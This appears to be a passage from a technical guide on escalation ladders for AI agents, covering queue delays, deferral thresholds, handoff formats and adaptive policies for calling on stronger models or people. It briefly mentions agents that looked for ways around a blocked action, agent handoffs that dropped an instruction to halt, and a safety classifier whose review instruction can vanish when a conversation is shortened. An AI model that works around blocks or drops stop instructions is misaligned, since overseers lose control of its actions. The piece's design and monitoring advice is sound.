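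| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Total delay added by one more case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 47 | 20 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 48 | 30 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 49 | 1 hour | 50 hours |

The last column includes the time the extra case takes and the delay it causes for everyone behind it. At 50 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing until the rush ends.

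The refund ladder passes 47 of every 1,000 requests to a person. If the shop receives 1,000 requests an hour, these cases take an average of 20 minutes. If a slightly stricter trigger passed 49, the average would rise to an hour. As with a busy substitute model, a test at low volume would not reveal this delay.

The earlier threshold rule compares the cost of passing a task on with the loss from an error, and that cost should include the delay. Suppose each hour of waiting costs the shop $1 in lost goodwill. One more case then costs $5.50 when 40 arrive per hour ($5 for the person's work and $0.50 for the delay), and $17.50 when 48 arrive. The table shows how this changes the confidence below which a request should go to the person.

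| Loss from an error | Threshold with 40 cases an hour | Threshold with 48 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 42% | Never pass on |
| $40 | 83% | 53% |
| $400 | 96% | 93% |

When the queue is busy, the shop should stop sending small refunds to staff but keep sending nearly all the large ones it normally sends. As small cases leave the queue, the delay shrinks and the thresholds can rise again.

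### A method that learns when to ask busy experts

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, developed a method that adjusts the threshold automatically. For each question, the system uses the model's confidence and the number of questions already waiting for an expert. It passes the question on if the expected loss from the model's answer is greater than the cost of a review plus the delay it would cause for later questions. The threshold therefore falls as the queue grows.

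The system also has to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from questions that an expert has reviewed. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time at some level, but gets its first three answers at that level right by luck. A system that trusts this perfect record will stop sending such questions to an expert, and may never correct its estimate.

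To avoid this, the method assumes that the model is less accurate than the reviews so far suggest. The margin is large when there are few reviews and shrinks as they accumulate. The method therefore consults the experts more often at first, when their answers are most informative.

Saketos and colleagues tested the method with two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They measured confidence as the share of a model's 20 sampled answers that agreed. The simulated queue held at most eight questions, and the experts could handle about one new question in three. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, plus 0.03 for each round a question waited.

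Each approach was compared with an ideal policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start. Over 100,000 questions, a variant of the method with a smaller safety margin had the lowest excess cost for both models on all three question sets. Taking the model's confidence at face value worked fairly well in mathematics, but on the medical questions its excess cost was 20 to 65 times the variant's. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

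The method assumes that experts are always right and that they answer hard questions as quickly as easy ones. The Claude Code study suggests that the first assumption can fail badly, especially when people have many requests to review. If accuracy falls as the number of cases grows, each escalation makes later ones less valuable as well as slower.

### Calling engineers less often when they are busy

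*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to repairing online services. The agent fixes faults that the experimenters introduce into Train Ticket, a test application of 41 connected services. It can attempt a repair, call an on-call engineer, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It decides whether to call an engineer based partly on how busy the engineers are.

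Dai and colleagues compared this agent with a version with a fixed threshold for calling an engineer. At a simulated on-call load of 0.5, the adaptive agent escalated 27.8% of decisions and the fixed version 37.1%. At a load of 0.8, the figures were 2.8% and 7.2%.

Overall, the adaptive agent did slightly better despite asking for less help. Its rate of false repairs (those that failed or made things worse) was 11.2%, compared with 12.4% for the fixed version. But these figures are averages over all levels of load, so they don't show whether false repairs became more common when the engineers were busiest.

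The training data are another reason for caution. The agent learned when to escalate from the outcomes of repairs by simulated operators, who were more likely to call for help when the team's load was high and the diagnosis uncertain. So the repairs they did carry out under high load were probably the clearer cases. The agent may have learned to associate high load with safe repairs, even though load doesn't make a repair safer.

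As a separate safeguard, before deciding whether to call anyone, the agent estimates how many services each repair could affect, how easily someone could undo it and how uncertain the prediction is. If a repair exceeds the limit on any one of the three, the agent rules it out. In one example, the payment service had a network fault, and the highest-scoring repair was a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The agent rejected the restart as too hard to reverse and cleared the service's open connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds. If no repair passes these checks, the agent escalates or waits. A builder who copies this design should make sure that a high load can't loosen the limits.

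### The danger of lowering scrutiny

A long queue delays reviews, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. The event that caused the queue may even make it less accurate. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, the shop will receive more refund requests than usual, and many will be of a kind the model has rarely seen.

Suppose the model is normally right on 80% of one group of $40 requests. With 48 cases an hour in the queue, the threshold is 53%, so the shop keeps the model's decisions at an expected loss of $8 each. If the model's accuracy on these requests has fallen to 50%, the expected loss is $20, while a review costs $18.70, including the delay and the reviewer's own errors. The requests should then go to staff, but a system that still assumes 80% accuracy will keep them. A fraudster could also exploit the rule by flooding the queue with doubtful claims until the shop starts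 to accept others without review.

As in an outage, the shop can hold a large refund until someone is free instead of accepting the model's decision. It can also keep sending staff a small random sample of all requests, however busy they are, so that it can detect a fall in accuracy. If the queue is full most days, the shop needs more staff or a better model, because a lower threshold would only hide the shortage.

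### What a handoff should contain

A person can decide quickly and well only if they receive the right information. Hospitals have studied this problem for longer than software companies have. In medicine, a handoff transfers both information and responsibility for the patient, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. An agent's handoff should also transfer both, because otherwise the agent and the person may both act on a case, or each may leave it to the other.

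I-PASS is a widely used format for handoffs between doctors. Its name stands for the five parts in the table, which an online shop could adapt as follows.

| Part of I-PASS | What a refund reviewer might receive |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | A $400 claim; the customer needs an answer by 5 p.m. |
| Patient summary | The customer returned the parcel late. The shop recorded delivery on Monday and the courier on Friday. Links to both records. |
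| Action list | Decide which date is right, then approve or refuse the refund. The agent can't approve more than $100. |
| Situational awareness | A payment attempt timed out at 2:05 p.m. and may have gone through. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The reviewer enters the amount and the reason before any payment goes out. |

The first use of I-PASS among junior doctors was associated with 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable adverse events, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. But hospitals introduced the format together with other measures, so these figures don't show the effect of the five headings alone. Controlled trials can have the same problem. In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (2018), Tam, Nijjar and colleagues randomized groups of doctors, but they tested a package of education, standard procedures, and a fixed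 time and place for face-to-face conversation.

Better handoffs don't always measurably improve outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures had improved 18 months after the intervention, but the rates of readmission and several complications did not differ significantly. Serious complications may have been too rare for a study of this size to detect a change.

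In a handoff, conversation may matter as much as the written form. *Handoffs and transitions in critical care* counts at least 65 studies of standardized handoffs from operating rooms to intensive care, and reports that standardization improved information exchange and patients' outcomes. The published protocols combine a template or checklist with a face-to-face discussion. The paper also reports that hospitals have trouble getting staff to adopt these protocols and keep following them. An agent can fill in a template every time, but a reviewer who gets only a written summary can't ask about what it leaves out, so the agent should remain available for questions or at least link each fact to its source.

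*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that an agent handing work to a person pass on the original request, the full conversation, any partial results and the state of the task when it failed. A short summary should explain what the agent was trying to do and which trigger caused the handoff. This is a design proposal, so it doesn't show that people make better decisions with this information.

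Commercial products already transfer much of this information. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce pass on the conversation history, and that Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary. The paper found nothing in their documentation to show that anyone tests whether the person has understood the case. The last part of I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points, is meant to check this. Having a reviewer type the refund amount is a crude equivalent, but it requires more attention than clicking "approve".

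Summaries can also weaken an instruction to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs between agents in which the first agent had found a reason to halt the work. A model checking the results found no loss of information when the handoff stated that reason directly, but found a loss in 28.3% of cases when the handoff put a deadline ahead of the problem or left the missing approval for a later agent to settle. A person might notice what is missing, but only if something else in the handoff hints at it. Blocks and outstanding approvals should therefore have their own fields, which the agent copies without rewording.

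If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, its classifier will block deployments. But the classifier reads this instruction from the conversation, so the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises users to add a fixed rule that denies the action.

### When nobody answers

An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. When a script runs Claude Code with no way to prompt a user and the agent reaches the limit on blocks, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work. This is the behavior according to the official documentation, although *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, says that repeated blocks abort the run. Claude Code also has a mode that denies every action that would normally need a user's approval, so the session never waits. If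 the safety check fails to return a result, Claude Code blocks the action.

In each of these cases, the absence of an answer counts as a refusal, which is a sensible default for actions that could do lasting harm. Whether the agent should continue depends on how much of the remaining work needs the blocked action. If one of a hundred refunds is waiting for approval, the agent can process the other 99. If everything depends on the approval, it should save its work and stop. Otherwise it may waste its budget looking for a way around the block, as the agents in the blocked repair tasks did.

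Refusing a request by default when nobody answers can do harm. A customer with a valid claim loses money if a shop rejects it because a manager was at lunch, and an emergency can't wait in a queue. For ordinary requests, the builder should set a deadline for an answer, name a second person to ask, and decide what happens if neither responds. The shop's agent might ask another manager after two hours and, if there is still no answer at the end of the day, tell the customer that the request is still open.

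An answer that arrives late may no longer fit the situation. Suppose the agent asks at 9 a.m. for approval to refund a customer and the reviewer gives it at 5 p.m., but a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone. The agent should recheck the key facts before acting, as it should at every other step. The approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. Similarly, if a user approves a destructive action in a conversation with Claude Code, its classifier normally treats the approval as covering that one action, and the user has to name the action's risky details, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite.

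## Building policies that adapt as the task unfolds

In most of the ladders described so far, the triggers and the order of the steps are fixed before the agent starts work. An adaptive policy lets the agent abandon a failing attempt early or skip a step that probably won't help, but it relies on estimates that a fixed ladder doesn't need.

### A small model that judges its own progress

*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) describes one of the simplest adaptive designs. A large model plans the task in the first few steps, and then a small model takes over. At each step, the small model writes a sentence or two about whether its latest work moved the task closer to completion, followed by TRUE or FALSE. If it writes FALSE, the large model takes control, then hands the work back once it judges that it has made progress or reaches its step limit.

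The large model gets two steps plus two more for each failed check in a row, up to a maximum. One failure gives it four steps, and two in a row give it six. A successful check resets the count. With very few steps, the large model might not get the agent past a difficult part of the task, but with no limit it could end up taking most of the steps.

Gao and colleagues added this policy to two existing research agents, DDV2 and WebSailor. The table shows their accuracy on 289 Chinese web research questions and their speed relative to the large model alone.

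| Policy | DDV2: accuracy | DDV2: speed | WebSailor: accuracy | WebSailor: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 18.3% | 1.54 | 14.2% | 2.03 |
| Random choice at each step | 22.3% | 1.12 | 14.9% | 1.20 |
| AgentCollab | 33.9% | 1.36 | 22.5% | 1.50 |
| Large model only | 34.6% | 1.00 | 25.5% | 1.00 |

With DDV2, the policy kept nearly all of the large model's accuracy in about three-quarters of the time. On 866 difficult mathematics questions, it scored 21.1% to the large model's 23.3% and was 2.3 times as fast. The growing allowance mattered less, since DDV2 with a fixed allowance scored 32.5% on the web questions, a difference of only four answers.

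The policy works only if the small model detects that it is stuck. Gao and colleagues found that the rate of false reports of progress was about 3% for DDV2 and 7% for WebSailor, and that the agents corrected over 95% of these reports within one step. They don't say whether the rates cover all checks or only those made while the agent was stuck. If an agent is stuck on one step in ten and 3% of all checks are false reports of progress, the checks miss 30% of the stuck steps.

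A very weak model may be a poor judge of its own work. Pairing WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one gave only 12.8% accuracy, compared with 22.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method works better when the two models differ more in ability, but the pair with the widest gap did badly. The 3-billion-parameter model may have failed to detect when it needed help, or its own steps may have been too poor for occasional help to fix.

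Checking progress less often saved DDV2 little time. When it checked every five steps instead of every step, its relative speed rose from 1.36 to 1.43, but its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.8%.

### Comparing the agent's state with past failures

*LEASH*, from October 2026, replaces the small model's opinion with a measurement. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers ran each weak model on 99 reference tasks, recorded its hidden states, and noted which tasks and parts of tasks succeeded. On a new task, the system scores the model's current state as

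uncertainty = (distance from the average success)² − (distance from the average failure)².

A high score means the state looks more like past failures than past successes. The method needs no further training of the model, but the builder must be able to read the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally allow.

The system checks the score before the first action and again after each action. If either score is too high, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. The builder sets the thresholds by choosing how many tasks to escalate. In the experiments, the target was half of all tasks, including a quarter before the first action. The later checks therefore had to catch a third of the remaining tasks:

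(0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1/3.

The system sets the threshold for these checks by taking the highest score from each reference run and finding the value that a third of those scores exceed. A threshold based on all the individual scores would usually escalate too many tasks, because a run of 30 actions has 30 chances to cross it.

The actual escalation rates were between 43% and 64%. A model with spare capacity could handle the extra cases, but a support team that had planned for 50 cases and received 64 might fall far behind.

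The test used 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% of them at $0.51 per task. The table compares the system with escalating about the same share of tasks at random.

| Weak model | Alone | Random escalation | LEASH | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
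| Nemotron 3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | $0.36 |

With Qwen3.5, the system completed two more tasks than Opus 5 alone and cost 19% less. Some of that success came from other parts of the design. A separate instance of Opus 5 divided each task into smaller goals and checked them. After a handover, the system also computed the weak model's uncertainty about the next step every three steps. If the uncertainty was high, the system discarded Opus 5's planned action and asked Opus 5 to reconsider.

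Without this observer, success with Qwen3.5 was 67.9%. The random baseline apparently had no observer either, so nearly half of the 12-point advantage over random escalation may have come from supervision after the handover. The check before the first action may have added nothing, because with the observer off, the later checks alone gave 71.7%, better than both kinds of check together.

During a run, the score predicted whether the current part of a task would fail only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.61 for Nemotron and 0.58 for Qwen3.8. It may still be useful because a stuck agent produces many suspicious states in a row. In one task, the weak agent spent 23 steps browsing without installing a software extension, so the system handed over to Opus 5, which installed it from the command line. The timing of the handover also seems to matter. On the tasks that the system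 escalated most often, success was 64.6% at $0.67 per task, compared with 60.4% at $0.79 when the researchers shuffled the handover times.

Builders who copy this method should keep all the steps from each task together when splitting data for fitting and testing. When the researchers didn't do this in a preliminary check, the AUROC rose to 0.997 because the estimator had been fitted on steps from the same tasks it was tested on.

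### Escalation as a stopping problem

Neither of these systems directly calculates whether the current attempt is still worth its cost. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a stopping problem. It is a single-author preprint from August 2026, so its results need more independent checking than those of an established method.

The agent maintains a belief, the probability that its finished answer will be right given the evidence so far. The evidence can include the probability the model assigns to each word as it writes. Suppose a model is right on 60% of tasks, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If it then produces a signal twice as common in right answers as in wrong ones, the odds double to 3 to 1 and the belief rises to 75%. A later signal three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones lowers the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

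The builder has to learn each signal's weight from runs with known outcomes, because a model can be confident and wrong. The simple update also assumes that the signals are independent once you know whether the answer is right. Signals in real text aren't independent in this way, so the belief can become too extreme.

Let b be the current belief, and let q, L and g keep their earlier meanings: the next model's chance of being right, the loss from an error and the cost of passing the task on. The full answer takes T steps, the agent has completed t of them, and each remaining step costs k. Finishing the answer then costs (T − t)k + (1 − b)L on average, and passing the task on costs g + (1 − q)L. Passing on is cheaper when

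b < q − g/L + (T − t)k/L.

The first two terms on the right are the earlier threshold, and the third adds the cost of the work the agent avoids by stopping now.

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.90, L is 1, g is 0.15, T is 40 and k is 0.002. The threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828 after the first step and 0.75 at the end. An agent with a belief of 0.80 should therefore pass the task on after the first step, when the expected loss is 0.278 from finishing and 0.25 from passing on. At the end, it should keep its answer, because the expected loss from doing so has fallen to 0.20.

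Shaikh points out that this formula compares passing the task on now with finishing it, but ignores the option of continuing for a while and passing it on later. Suppose that after the first step the agent believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right, and that ten more steps, costing 0.02 in total, would reveal for certain whether it will be. The agent would then finish 60% of tasks for another 0.058 each and pass on the other 40% for 0.25 each. The average cost would be about 0.155, compared with 0.25 for passing everything on immediately.

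A better policy works backwards from the last step. For every possible belief at that step, it finds the choice with the lower expected loss, then uses those losses to find the better choice one step earlier, and so on back to the start. In the simulation, this gave thresholds of 2% to 8% before the last step and 75% at the last step. Waiting added so little loss and provided so much information that the agent stopped early only when it was almost certain to fail.

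| Rule | Tasks passed on | Right answers | Running cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula above | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| One constant threshold, tuned | Not reported | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Thresholds worked out backwards | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

A constant threshold did almost as well as the best policy, which suggests that a builder can start with one. The accuracy figures are too optimistic. They exceed the stronger model's 90% because the simulation gives that model the same chance of success on every task, including tasks that are hard for the weaker model.

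Shaikh also proved a limit on the damage from poor estimates. At the threshold where both choices cost the same, the average excess cost of a decision is at most

L × the average gap between the agent's belief and the best belief its evidence allows.

If that gap averages 10 percentage points and an error costs $40, bad estimates cost at most $4 per decision. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule, but the simulation only partly supports this. All three rules in the table used the same accurate beliefs, yet the backward calculation cost 23% less than the formula once errors are included. The proof compares the same rule under worse and better beliefs, so it can't show whether the rule itself is bad.

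Calibration alone isn't enough either. An agent that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated if it is right on 60% of tasks, but its reports don't help decide which tasks to escalate. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score penalizes both poor calibration and uninformative estimates.

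In a test with real models on 257 programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 62.3% and the 7B version solved 80.9%. The 7B model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the 1.5B model failed. The belief was little better than guessing at the start of an answer, with an AUROC of 0.51, but reached 0.76 by the end.

With a constant threshold of 50%, the agent escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. It solved 74.7% of tasks and used slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone. A policy that let the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to escalate solved 75.0%, but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone.

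These savings may not save money, because the comparison counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally. By that measure, the larger model might have been the best choice for every task, since it was more accurate and may have used a similar number of tokens, though Shaikh gives no token count for it. Shaikh also tested only one pair of models and did not test the formula or the backward calculation.

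### Choosing again among all the models

Cascade routing, which Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues first proposed in 2024, also adapts the order of the models. After each answer, it reconsiders every model it has not yet used, so it can skip some or go back to a cheaper one. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2025) is the published version.

Before each call, it scores every set of models that includes those it has already used:

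score = expected quality of the best answer in the set − λ × total cost of the set.

Here λ is the weight on cost. If quality is the chance of being right and an error costs L, λ should be 1/L. The method finds the set of models with the highest score and runs the cheapest one it hasn't yet run. It then updates its estimates and repeats until the highest-scoring set is the one it has already run.

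In an example from the paper, a cheap model costs 0.5 and has an expected quality of 0.5, while an expensive one costs 1 and has an expected quality of 0.8. With λ at 0.1, the cheap model scores 0.45, the expensive one 0.70 and the pair 0.65, so the method starts with the expensive model. If its answer turns out to have an estimated quality of only 0.1, stopping scores 0 and adding the cheap model scores 0.35, so the method tries the cheap model next. With λ at 1, it would have started with the cheap model. The full method also accounts for uncertainty in these estimates, which makes a second answer somewhat more valuable.

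Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal given the estimates it receives, so it needs a good prediction of each model's quality before the call and a good assessment of the answer afterwards. It also assumes that the system can recognize the best of several answers. The number of possible sets of models doubles with each added model, reaching 2,048 for eleven models, although the method can discard many of them early.

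The table shows average quality over a range of budgets, on a scale of 0 to 100. RouterBench contains stored answers from eleven models, and the experimenters simulated quality estimates by adding random noise to the true values. SWE-Bench tests models on fixing real software problems.

| Method | RouterBench, little noise | RouterBench, much noise | SWE-Bench, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model chosen in advance | 83.3 | 72.7 | 40.5 |
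| Fixed order, ordinary thresholds | 84.5 | 69.8 | 38.5 |
| Fixed order, improved stopping rule | 84.5 | 70.3 | 53.2 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 | 54.1 |

On SWE-Bench, nearly all of the gain over ordinary thresholds came from a better rule for when to continue, and being able to change the order added less than a point. The system also had the advantage of checking its answers with the benchmark's own tests, while a deployed agent would have to write its own.

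With more realistic confidence scores, cascade routing beat the best alternative on exam and reasoning questions by little more than a point at most. On a mix of mathematics and programming tasks with specialist models, it scored 58.2, the same as choosing one model in advance. The type of task already showed which model to use, so there was little to learn from the first answer.

### Learning from a person's corrections

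The builder of any of these systems can estimate its settings once and leave them fixed. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a ladder that keeps adjusting its thresholds during use. The ladder has a small model, a large model and a person, and the versions described include Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

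The small model answers first. The system then prompts a model to judge whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The large model can do this check, which costs less than writing its own answer because reading text is cheaper than generating it. A statistical model fitted to 100 examples converts the comparison into a calibrated probability that the answer is correct and estimates the uncertainty of that probability.

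If the estimate of an answer's chance of being right is too uncertain, the system sends the question to the person. Otherwise, it keeps the answer if that chance is above a threshold and calls the large model if it is below. The large model's answer goes to the person only if its estimate is too uncertain. The system would therefore give the user an answer with an estimated 30% chance of being right, as long as the uncertainty is low. To prevent this, a builder should check the large model's estimated chance of being right as well as the uncertainty.

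The thresholds aim to minimize

chance of keeping an error + a × computing cost + h × chance of asking the person,

where a and h are weights that the builder chooses. Each time the person decides a case, the system adds it to its data and moves the thresholds slightly in the direction that lowers this total. The calculation takes the chance of an error from the calibrated score, so a builder should also use the person's answers to refit the calibration.

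Fanconi and van der Schaar report that the cascade was in most cases more accurate than a single model on general-knowledge and medical exam questions, while reducing cost. The method treats the person's answer as correct, so if it had learned from the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, it might have learned to ask for help less often.

### Feedback on only some of the cases

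A ladder that learns from a person's decisions gets data only on the cases it escalated to that person. In the earlier count of 1,000 refund requests, the person received 47. The strong model had been right on 24 of these, or 51%, but it was right on 79% of all the requests it received. A policy that learned only from the 47 would greatly underestimate the strong model's accuracy. It would also learn nothing about the 953 requests that the models decided themselves, including the 83 they got wrong.

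Saketos and colleagues use a safety margin that makes a policy less likely to stop asking an expert too early, but a later drop in accuracy could still go unnoticed in the cases the policy no longer refers.

The random sample suggested earlier for busy periods is therefore useful at all times. If each decision the model keeps has a 2% chance of review, each reviewed decision counts as 50 when the policy estimates the model's accuracy. For the refund shop, this adds about 19 reviews per 1,000 requests and costs $95, which is a lot for a ladder that costs $267 to run. A 0.5% sample would cost about $24 but take four times as long to collect the same amount of data.

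Customer complaints can't replace this sample, since a customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to complain. The sample must also include decisions where the model's confidence was very high, because an adaptive policy is least likely to escalate those.

### Confident mistakes

Extra reviews can reveal that a model is often confidently wrong, but not which of its future answers will be wrong. Shaikh simulated this problem by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. As these tasks rose from zero to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked for help less often as it made more mistakes, passing on 37% of tasks, down from 47%.

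No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both produce the same signals. The policy needs evidence from another source, such as a program's test results or a courier's delivery record. Shaikh suggests comparing answers from several models, which can help, but models often make the same mistakes. A delivery record is better evidence for a refund decision because it doesn't depend on any model's output.

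### Changed models, changed users and audits

An adaptive policy can also become outdated. After a model update, the same confidence score may mean a different chance of being right, and hidden states from the old model may be useless as a reference. *LEASH* uses separate reference data for each weak model. With Qwen3.5, increasing the reference tasks from 40 to 99 raised the AUROC of the first check from 0.70 to 0.77. A builder may therefore need about a hundred labeled tasks after each model change, and can use a fixed ladder while collecting them.

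A change in users is harder to notice because the software stays the same. Changes in price are the easiest to handle. Shaikh's design keeps the estimate of success separate from the costs, so a new price only requires recalculating the thresholds.

Keeping the agent's estimate of success separate from the escalation threshold makes decisions easier to audit. With a fixed ladder, an auditor can point to the rule that sent a request to a person. An adaptive policy may treat two similar customers differently because the threshold changed between their requests. If the log records an estimated 70% chance of success and a threshold of 75%, the auditor can reproduce the decision. They can also check whether answers with an estimate of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Neither check is possible if the builder trains a model to output only "continue" or "escalate".

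The log should also record the model version, the costs and the steps that were available. The reasons the small model writes in AgentCollab are easier to read, but a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. Even a complete log doesn't make different treatment fair, so a shop may decide to keep some thresholds fixed during the day.

### Fixed limits with room to adapt

A policy can't safely learn about rare disasters by trial and error. Suppose an action causes a $50,000 loss once in every 10,000 uses, or $5 per use on average. After 1,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that it has caused no loss, in which case a policy that learns only from outcomes would treat it as risk-free. The builder should set fixed limits on such actions and let the policy adapt only within them.

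For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Fixed limit | What can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $100 | A person must approve | The order in which cases reach staff |
| Smaller refunds | Confidence of at least 50%, or a person decides | The threshold, between 50% and 85% |
| Choice of model | Only models the shop has tested on refunds | Which model starts and when to switch |
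| Attempts | Two payment retries and ten model calls | The agent may stop sooner |
| Duplicate payments | One identifying key per refund | Nothing |
| Customer asks for a person | The agent hands over | Nothing |
| Review of kept decisions | A random 1% | Extra reviews where errors seem to be rising |

Ordinary code first removes every step that the limits forbid. For each remaining step, the policy adds the running cost to the expected loss from an error, then chooses the step with the lowest total. The code checks the limits again before the agent acts, in case the amount or the type of action has changed. The policy can be more cautious than the limits but never less, and only a person can change the limits. The repair agent that Dai and colleagues tested has a similar division between limits and policy.

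The limits will cause some needless escalations. If 3% of requests are for more than $100, reviewing them all costs up to $150 per 1,000 requests, even though the strong model would have decided many of them correctly. The shop can raise the limit if reviews show that large refunds are no riskier than small ones, but a person should make that decision.

### When a fixed ladder is the better choice

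An adaptive policy has to save enough to pay for its development. With Qwen3.5, *LEASH* saved about 10 cents per task over using Opus 5 for everything. If building and maintaining the policy costs $10,000, it needs about 100,000 tasks to break even. A business with 200 tasks a week would wait almost ten years, and the models would change long before then.

A fixed order is also enough when tasks are similar. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that, for a cascade with a fixed order, ordinary thresholds are as good as their improved stopping rule only when neither each model's cost nor the expected quality of the later models depends on the request, and running several models is no better than using the last one alone. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the closer they come, the less a builder gains from the more complex rule.

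If the available signals barely distinguish success from failure, an adaptive policy mostly reacts to noise, and a fixed ladder works without computing them. If the strong model costs little compared with an error, the agent can start with it, as in the refund count. A fixed number of retries is also enough when failures are as regular as those of the payment service.

A fixed ladder is also preferable when someone must approve the agent's behavior in advance. A ladder with three steps and two triggers has few enough paths that a reviewer can test them all. If thresholds change with every correction, the reviewer can approve only their limits and the method for adjusting them, and the policy may behave differently a month later.

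## Testing and monitoring a ladder

Fixed and adaptive ladders need much the same tests. A builder can carry them out in this order:

1. Collect past requests with known right outcomes. Use some to set the thresholds and keep the rest sealed for a final test.
2. Run every step on every request and calculate the measures below.
3. Compare the ladder with a simpler one, starting both from the same saved states.
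4. Break each fallback path on purpose.
5. Launch the ladder for a random share of customers while the old system serves the rest.
6. Audit a random sample of the decisions that no person saw, and repeat the earlier tests when something changes.

The first four stages put no customers at risk and can rule out a bad ladder cheaply.

### What to measure at each step

The table applies the measures to the earlier count of 1,000 refund requests.

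| Measure | Calculation | Small model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks reached | Tasks received ÷ all tasks | 100% | 22% |
| False acceptance | Wrong results kept ÷ all results kept | 60/780 = 7.7% | 23/173 = 13.3% |
| Needless escalation | Right answers passed on ÷ all answers passed on | 80/220 = 36% | 24/47 = 51% |
| Rescue | Wrong answers that the next step corrects ÷ wrong answers passed on | 98/140 = 70% | Unknown |
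| Harm | Right answers that the next step gets wrong ÷ right answers passed on | 4/80 = 5% | Unknown |
| Time | From arrival at the step to its decision | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Cost | Running cost ÷ tasks received | $0.01 | $0.10 |

The unknown entries show why a step should save its answer even when it passes the task on. The person decided 43 of 47 requests correctly, and the strong model had been right on 24 of the 47, so the net gain was 19. The person may have corrected 19 wrong answers and overturned no right ones, or corrected 23 and overturned four right ones. In the second case, the shop might gain more by showing the person the strong model's reasons than by changing the trigger.

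Reports also need to state the denominator of each rate. The small model's 60 false acceptances are 7.7% of the results it kept but 30% of the 200 errors it made. The builder should record the slowest times as well as the average.

### Cases kept from people

Many companies judge a customer-service agent by containment, the share of cases that never reach a person. The refund ladder handles 953 of 1,000 cases without a person, a containment rate of 95.3%, but 83 of those decisions are wrong. Removing the person would raise containment to 100%, but it would also raise total errors from 87 to 106.

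Containment rates count customers who got what they needed together with those who gave up trying to reach a person. Angselius Schönbeck's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* overstates this problem by arguing that containment measures whether customers gave up. CX Today's *Why AI Trained to Say “No” Is Failing Your Customers* distinguishes resolving 70% of interactions without a repeat contact from deflecting 70% of calls.

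A builder therefore needs a separate measure of quality. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports both the automation rate and the error rate for a support agent. The agent handled 80.8% of cases automatically in a live comparison, and between 84.4% and 87.8% in the four weeks after launch. Experts checked 747 interactions from the comparison and found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions and 25.9% of the control group's. The rise in automation after launch doesn't show whether the agent's error rate stayed that low.

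The error rate also depends on how errors are defined. In another set of 722 conversation segments, experts found critical errors in only 0.7%. A company could truthfully quote either 9.3% or 0.7% for the same agent, so it should decide what counts as a serious error before testing.

Repeat contacts and ratings can fill some of the gap, but the two can disagree, as Wang and colleagues found at Alibaba.

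### Why old conversations mislead

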